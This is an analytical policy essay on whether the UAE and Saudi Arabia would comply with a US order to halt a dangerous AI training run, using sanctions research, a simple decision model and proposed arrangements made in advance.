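Studies that count only punishments make coercion look weaker than it is. Suppose Washington threatens ten partners and six give in at once. It punishes the other four, and one of those then gives in. Coercion has worked in seven of the ten cases, but someone who studied only the punishments would find one success in four.

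This is a selection effect, meaning that the cases studied differ systematically from those left out. Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) found that only 5 of the 116 cases in the standard sanctions dataset had ended at the threat stage. One was the American pressure on South Korea in 1975. Friendly governments have good reason to keep such episodes secret, because the target does not want to be seen giving in and Washington does not want to embarrass it.

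Secrecy makes threats hard to study, so Drezner used 195 American disputes over trade, labour standards and the environment, where formal procedures leave a record of threats.

| Type of dispute | Success when the US only threatened | Success when it imposed sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Environmental rules | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
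| All | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

Of the 115 successes, 90 came before any sanctions were imposed, so a study of imposed sanctions alone would have missed them. These disputes involved lower stakes than a halt order would. Drezner argued that higher stakes should make success less common overall, but that most successes should still come before any punishment.

A larger dataset shows a smaller gap between the success rates of threats and imposed sanctions. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases worldwide, of which 567 ended as threats and 845 led to sanctions. If negotiated settlements count as successes and unknown outcomes as failures, threats succeeded in 262 cases (46%) and sanctions in 314 (37%). If only full or partial surrender counts as success, the overall success rate falls from 41% to 27%.

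Walentek and colleagues used the same data to ask which threats work. Threats were much more likely to succeed when the expected cost to the target was higher. They also did better relative to imposed sanctions when the two countries had close diplomatic ties, measured by how many formal alliances separated them. The researchers reasoned that friendly countries can judge each other's resolve more accurately. The UAE and Saudi Arabia know American officials well, but neither has a defence treaty with the United States, and what they have learned about American resolve may not make American threats more effective.

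The selection effect is better supported than the explanation for it. In the usual model, a target that expects to give in under sanctions gives in when threatened, so the targets that hold out are mostly those that would also resist sanctions. Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, derived six predictions about how each side should respond to the other's costs and interests, and found no support for them. Threats often succeed, but governments may not anticipate each other's moves as carefully as the model and the decision rule assume.

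Selection can also make threats look more effective than they are because, as Drezner acknowledged, a government may not make a threat it expects to fail. Washington chose to confront South Korea while Seoul's weapons programme was young. In an AI emergency, Washington might have to issue a halt order wherever the dangerous run was, including at a site where it would normally have avoided a confrontation.

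### Starting and stopping

The most discouraging statistical result for a halt order comes from *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014), which studied countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000. Since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible, sanctions have generally failed to stop nuclear programmes already under way, but they have deterred dependent countries from starting one. The governments that went ahead anyway were mostly isolated and had little to lose.

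Miller would expect sanctions to deter states like the UAE and Saudi Arabia. If Washington announced in advance which training runs it would not tolerate and how it would respond to them, both governments might never permit such a run. No such rule exists, and an order issued halfway through a run would be the kind of case in which sanctions have usually failed.

A halt order might, however, be more effective if the host had not expected it. Miller's dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, uses Pakistan and Taiwan to argue that a credible threat can stop an existing programme if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. A host that allowed a run without expecting Washington to object could reconsider when it learned otherwise, but one that went ahead expecting an order would already have decided that it could bear the consequences.

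### How much carries over

None of these partners had to answer within days. Taiwan took about two months, and in Morgan and colleagues' data, only half of the sanctions cases with known end dates ended within a year. The delay came largely from bargaining, and few of the demands carried a short deadline, so the record does not prove that a fast answer is impossible. An operator can stop a run in minutes once the country's rulers agree. But partners also used bargaining to get concessions that made agreement tolerable. Bonn obtained changes to the NPT, and Seoul obtained a promise about troops. A government with 48 hours to decide would have to take American assurances largely on trust.

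Secrecy also helped secure compliance. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan quietly to avoid alarming China and Japan, and the dispute over Khalifa port became public only after work had stopped. A president could deliver a halt order by telephone, but shutting down the whole Stargate UAE site would interrupt service to many customers, and reporters would soon ask why. The Saudi government could more easily stop a run in private at a Humain cluster with few outside tenants.

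The partners that gave up nuclear work still had American protection, which reduced their need for a bomb. Washington could similarly offer a host access to American models in place of the run it stopped. That would be a poor substitute if the host believed that whoever finished such a run would gain a permanent lead. Such a belief does not seem to have driven any of the nine cases, though Pakistan probably came nearest. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan, which had no American promise to defend it from India, continued its nuclear work.

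Keeping an AI training run stopped would be harder than keeping a reactor closed, because rebuilding a dismantled reactor takes years, while an operator that still has its chips can resume a saved run within hours. Occasional inspections were enough for many nuclear sites, but here they would leave long gaps in which a run could restart. A large cluster is, however, harder to hide than South Korea's plutonium experiment was.

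## How an AI crisis could change the host's decision

The partners in those older disputes could expect to deal with Washington on much the same terms a year later, whatever they answered. A host in an AI crisis might doubt that if it believed the training run would decide which countries held power afterwards, or was about to cause a disaster. Either belief changes the values in the decision rule, under which the host obeys if (p − r) × L is greater than C. C is the cost of obeying, L the threatened loss, p the chance that Washington punishes a refusal, and r the chance that the host suffers the loss even though it obeyed.

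### Five crises

The table applies the rule to five crises, using the same scale as the earlier examples. The values are illustrative, so the reasons for the differences between rows matter more than the exact results.

| Crisis | C | L | p | r | (p − r) × L | Host's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plainly dangerous system that the host also fears | −30 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 40 | Obeys |
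| A disputed warning | 30 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 25 | Refuses, narrowly |
| An order to stop while American sites keep running | 50 | 150 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 37.5 | Refuses |
| A race in which the compute seems decisive | 90 | 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 18 | Refuses |
| An AI crisis during a regional war | 25 | 200 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 40 | Obeys |

A host that fears the AI system would stop the run without being threatened. Suppose that by stopping, it loses work worth 20 but avoids an expected harm of 50. C is then −30, so the host gains by stopping even if Washington threatens nothing. A threat might even backfire by making the host suspect that Washington has another motive. The two governments could still disagree about what happens next, for instance if the host stopped the run but kept a copy of the weights to study.

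When a warning is disputed, the host has to judge whether the danger is real. In the table, the host loses 35 by stopping, and letting the run continue would harm it by 100 if the warning is right. If the host thinks the warning has a 5% chance of being right, the expected harm is 5, so C is 30 and it narrowly refuses. At 20%, C falls to 15 and it obeys. The decision changes at 10%, so Washington would not have to convince the host that a disaster was likely. It would still have to show some evidence, which might be secret or explain how to reproduce the danger. Because the Commerce Department lifted its June 2026 order to Anthropic after 18 days, a host could also reasonably guess that the next alarm would pass.

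A host can refuse even when it depends far more heavily on the United States. In the third crisis, L is 150, but Washington has told the host to stop while American sites keep running. Obeying therefore means falling behind, which raises C to 50. The order also looks like an attempt to keep the technology under American control. A host that sees it that way will suspect that it will eventually lose its chips or its protection whatever it does now, which raises r. Washington would have to threaten a loss of more than 200 to make the host comply.

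A halt order covering only the Abu Dhabi site is quite plausible, since the June order to Anthropic targeted only foreigners. OpenAI could then, in principle, move a saved run to Texas and resume it there.

If compute seems likely to decide the race, no threat is enough with these numbers, because even with certain punishment and a perfect American assurance, the left-hand side would be 60, below a C of 90. The UAE may be closer to this way of thinking than Saudi Arabia is. *Global Compute and National Security* (Janet Egan, 2025), written for the think tank CNAS, cites reports that Sheikh Tahnoon is a "true believer" in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most human work, and expects it to bring an economic and national security revolution. Saudi Arabia appeared to treat compute as one investment among several. But a ruler who expects AI to become that powerful may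 also be more willing to believe a warning about it, so the same belief that could make the UAE harder to coerce in one crisis could make it easier to persuade in another.

During a regional war, L is larger because the host needs interceptors and missile warnings immediately. Washington also needs the host's bases, so p is only 0.3. The host obeys in the table, but r might rise to 0.2 if interceptors were so scarce that the host expected to go short even after obeying. The left-hand side would then be 20, and the host would refuse.

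The war would also affect C. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards targeted Amazon's Bahrain data centre because it supported American military and intelligence operations, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). A host might be glad of a reason to shut down a site that was being attacked. But the March strikes also disrupted banking and payments, according to Kahn's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). A government at war would resist any order that did the same. An order limited to training would be easier to accept. The attacks do not seem to have made compute less attractive to Gulf rulers. Soliman's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (2026) argues that Iran tried and failed to make investors and governments hesitate over the UAE's plans.

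### The objection that future losses may not count

A host that defied a halt order would suffer most of the losses later, when chips failed to arrive or air-defence batteries ran short of parts. The central objection to relying on dependence to secure compliance is that an AI crisis could weaken what the political scientist Robert Axelrod called the "shadow of the future", the influence of expected future dealings on present behaviour. A host that thinks the next few weeks will settle everything has little reason to worry about chip deliveries two years from now.

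Writers on the Gulf deals have come close to raising this objection. In Arab News' *Oil to algorithms*, Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, repeats Just Security's warning that the Gulf states might try to seize the chips. Egan asks what would happen if the UAE acquired enough compute to overtake the United States and no longer needed American partners.

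Suppose that 20 of a threatened loss of 100 would fall during the crisis and the other 80 afterwards. With L at 100, C at 20, p at 0.5 and r at 0.1, the host obeys. If it sees a 50% chance that the crisis will make the later losses irrelevant, L falls to 20 + 0.5 × 80, or 60, and the left-hand side is 24, so it still obeys. At 75%, L is 40 and the left-hand side is 16, so it refuses. In this example, the host refuses if it puts the chance above 62.5%.

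The host might come to believe this because it expected to win the race and replace American protection with something better. It might also expect a catastrophe that would leave nothing to protect, but then it would refuse to halt only if it thought that stopping its own run would not help prevent it.

A host could also defy Washington because it expected the United States to abandon it anyway. That belief raises r but does not change L. If the United States gained a commanding lead in AI, it might have less use for Gulf money, electricity and bases. If obeying helps the United States gain that lead, the host may fear making itself dispensable.

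### Why a frightened host might still obey

The main reply is that fear often drives a state towards its protector, as it did the UAE during the war with Iran. A ruler who thinks AI will decide the future must also consider who is likely to control it, and the leading developers are American and Chinese. If an American victory seems likely, good relations with Washington afterwards matter more, so L rises. In the example of the race, the host would obey if L rose from 60 to more than 150 and r fell from 0.4 to 0.1. For r to fall, Washington would have to convince the host that it would share the benefits.

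Seized chips may also be of little use to the host. AGSI describes Saudi Arabia as becoming an AI landlord, which provides the building and the power while the tenant brings the chips, models and customers. A host that seized the chips would lose the models and the customers. The American operator could encrypt the model weights, hold the keys in the United States and lock its software from there. The host would then have to rebuild the control systems of an unfamiliar cluster after many of the people who understood it had left.

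The chips would still have some value. CFR's *Trump’s AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025) pointed out that the United States has a monopoly on only one ingredient of advanced AI, the design of the best chips. A seizure would give the host those chips, and it could download a Chinese model and probably have it running on them within days or weeks. Continuing an American company's training run without its software and staff would be much harder, and starting a competitive run from scratch would probably take months.

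Both replies are fairly convincing about the seizure of an American-run site. They are weaker for a cluster that G42 or Humain already operates, because the host would not need to seize it and its own engineers know how to run the machines.

### Seizure, delay and feigned compliance

The next table gives the host's expected loss from each choice as its concern about the future fades. As before, 20 of the loss falls during the crisis and 80 afterwards. The host immediately loses 20 by obeying, 8 by stopping late, 5 by pretending and nothing by refusing. Seizure also brings no immediate loss, assuming the value of the captured chips cancels out the loss of American staff, models and customers. The chance of then suffering the threatened loss is 10% after obeying, 25% after stopping late, 20% after pretending (35% if inspectors are present), 50% after refusing and 90% after a seizure.

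| Host's choice | Later losses count in full (L = 100) | 75% chance that they will not matter (L = 40) | Certain that they will not matter (L = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey on time | 30 | 24 | 22 |
| Stop late | 33 | 18 | 13 |
| Pretend to obey, without inspectors | 25 | 13 | 9 |
| Pretend to obey, with inspectors | 40 | 19 | 12 |
| Refuse openly | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Seize an American-run site | 90 | 36 | 18 |

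Stopping late is better for the host than obeying if it sees more than a 25% chance that the crisis will make later losses irrelevant. Open refusal is better than obeying only if that chance is above 62.5%. At an American-run site, the alternative to seizure is to stand aside while the operator stops the run, and the host loses about as much by doing this as by obeying. Seizure is better than standing aside only if the host is about 94% sure that later losses will not matter. Dependence could therefore prevent a seizure in almost any crisis but not a delay.

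The threshold for seizure depends heavily on how much the host values the captured cluster. If the host valued it at 20, after allowing for the lost staff and models, the threshold would drop from 94% to 62.5%. A host could also take control without sending in soldiers. Brookings notes that governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or alter their operations. Egan observes that the Saudi ruler can change laws within weeks if they obstruct the state's aims, and that hereditary rulers ultimately hold all authority in the UAE. A decree forbidding local staff to shut down a "strategic national facility" might look less hostile than an armed takeover, so the host might expect a milder punishment. The decree would have much the same effect as a takeover if the operator could not stop the run from abroad.

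A host that delays is hard to punish because it appears to be cooperating. Each request for evidence or legal papers would seem reasonable, and Washington would have to decide whether to sanction a government that had promised to stop within days, without knowing whether it intended to do so.

If no inspectors are present, feigned compliance is the host's best choice in every column of the table. A large cluster's power use makes it hard to run in secret, but the host could keep the chips on and claim that they were serving hospitals or ministries. A bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 would require location checks on chips, according to Axios, but these would not expose the deception because they show where a chip is, not what it is computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security has an export control officer in the UAE, according to the July 2026 rule in the Federal Register. That officer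 works with local authorities to keep American goods from reaching forbidden buyers, a job that does not include watching a training run around the clock.

### When only hours remain

If the run will finish in 48 hours, a request for two days of consultation amounts to a refusal. A chip cutoff would have little effect in that time, because even if the host were receiving 500,000 chips a year, it would lose only about 2,700. Inspectors might not reach the building before the deadline, and the host could not properly examine the evidence, so even a well-founded order would look to it like a disputed warning.

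American operators would be the best hope for a quick halt, since Anthropic needed only about seven hours to switch off its models in June. At a site run by G42 or Humain, it would help that few people are in charge and that the ruler would not need a parliament's approval. Washington would have to rely on existing trust and procedures.

### What the two sides could settle in advance

Six kinds of arrangement, if made before a crisis starts, could make a host country more likely to comply with a halt order. The table shows how far each has progressed in the two countries.

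| Arrangement | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for halting a run | None known | None known |
| American-owned operators | Planned for Stargate UAE; promised for G42 | Some American tenants, but Humain plans to run its own sites |
| Data centres under foreign law | Proposal | Draft law |
| Compensation for a halt | None known | None known |
| A joint channel for AI warnings | A working group on the AI partnership, with no known crisis role | None known |
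| An American promise to stop its own runs | None known | None known |

The US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* promises a 1-gigawatt data centre that meets "robust US security standards", easier Emirati investment in the United States, and a working group to monitor progress. The published text has no procedure for stopping an AI run. According to Combs (2025), *UAE ambassador promotes technology security of AI acceleration plans with US*, the Emirati ambassador in Washington said approved organisations would follow "extensive physical and cybersecurity protocols" under a Regulated Technology Environment. These protocols protect chips and data from outsiders, whereas a halt order would restrict authorised users.

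From what is public, the Saudi agreements appear similar. The White House described the November 2025 AI memorandum as giving the kingdom access to American systems while protecting American technology from foreign influence. The next day the two countries signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership, which covers the supply of advanced chips, according to AGSI. The joint statement in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, US Sign Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership* includes a reference to deepening "shared security commitments", but the phrase is too vague to establish what either side must do in an emergency.

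A useful halt clause would specify who could invoke it, what evidence they must show, how quickly the operator must act, who could inspect the site and when the run could resume. Obeying would be less humiliating under such a clause, because the host would be carrying out its own agreement. The clause might also address the UAE's complaints about American export controls. CSIS found that Emirati officials accepted the security reasons for the controls but were frustrated by how Washington applied them. The clause would still need a means of enforcement, because a host that no longer cared about getting future chips would not care much about breaking a promise either.

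A crisis could also strengthen American assurances. At the working group's first meeting, the United States called its commitments "ironclad", according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*. They included continued Emirati access to American chips, given demonstrable security compliance. If obeying a halt order counted as compliance, a host that obeyed could cite this specific promise. But the promise is limited, because the July 2026 rule gave G42's approval an expiry date.

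American ownership could bring an operator such as G42 under American law, but the host could still give it conflicting orders. American control of the encryption keys and management software would also help, because the company could then act from abroad even if its local staff could not.

Data embassies, which are data centres in one country that operate under the law of another, would address that conflict. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces the idea to a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would allow three versions, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law*. In a private hub, the guest country would run the site itself. In an extended hub, authorised companies would run it under the guest country's law. Both would need an agreement between the two governments. In a virtual hub,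 a local provider would run the site under a foreign state's jurisdiction.

A virtual hub comes closest to what Washington would need at a Saudi-run site, because Saudi authorities would help enforce binding foreign orders there. But CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* warns that the authorities could intervene if they judged that an activity threatened the kingdom's national interests. Riyadh could probably use that power to block a halt order in the crises where it most wanted a run to continue. The draft law would also give a guest country 120 days to retrieve its data if its agreement ended, according to EnterpriseAM. If Riyadh respected that period in a crisis, American companies would have time to remove their model weights.

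CSIS describes both the Emirati and Saudi digital embassies as proposals. The UAE may be reluctant to give up much authority. An executive at Khazna, G42's data-centre company, told Arab News that the country was clearly moving towards infrastructure that keeps critical data under its own jurisdiction. A treaty could go further than a data embassy. Egan cites Pine Gap, an intelligence facility in central Australia that Australia and the United States established by treaty in 1966 and staff together. But Egan offers it as a model for Australia, and recommends keeping the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies. A Gulf government that walked away from the F-35 over American restrictions might not accept such a base for its most important computers.

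Washington could afford to compensate a host for idling a large cluster for several months if Congress approved the money. Stargate UAE's 1-gigawatt cluster costs $30 billion. If it lost all its value evenly over four years, idling it for a month would waste about $625 million, a small fraction of what the war with Iran has cost the Pentagon. In the disputed-warning example, a payment worth 10 to the host would lower C from 30 to 20 and change its decision. No likely payment would persuade a host that expected the run to decide the future, and a generous payment might tempt an operator to start alarming runs in order to be paid to stop them.

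A joint warning channel would help the host judge a disputed warning. Technical staff from both countries could agree beforehand on which test results should cause alarm, and the host could then check the evidence against a standard it had helped to write. The nearest existing commitments come from Paris. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that companies including OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, which promises shutdown mechanisms and shared alerts about serious incidents. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacked enforcement. The US government did not sign it, so the Call gives a Gulf ruler no channel to Washington.

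The UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026 alongside the United States and eight other countries, but Saudi Arabia did not (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The declaration covers the unauthorised transfer and misuse of technology, not authorised runs that become dangerous. Still, officials who already meet to discuss stolen technology could add emergency warnings to their agenda.

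An American promise to stop comparable runs at home would probably do most to make a halt order acceptable. In the example where American sites keep running, suppose the promise lowered C from 50 to 20 and r from 0.25 to 0.1. The left-hand side would rise from 37.5 to 60, and the host would obey. Under the 2025 deal, the UAE also agreed to build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own, according to *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The two governments could pair those sites, so that an order to idle one in Abu Dhabi would also idle one in the United States. The Emiratis would want proof that the American site had stopped, so Washington would have to let their inspectors into American data centres on the same terms it demanded in the Gulf.
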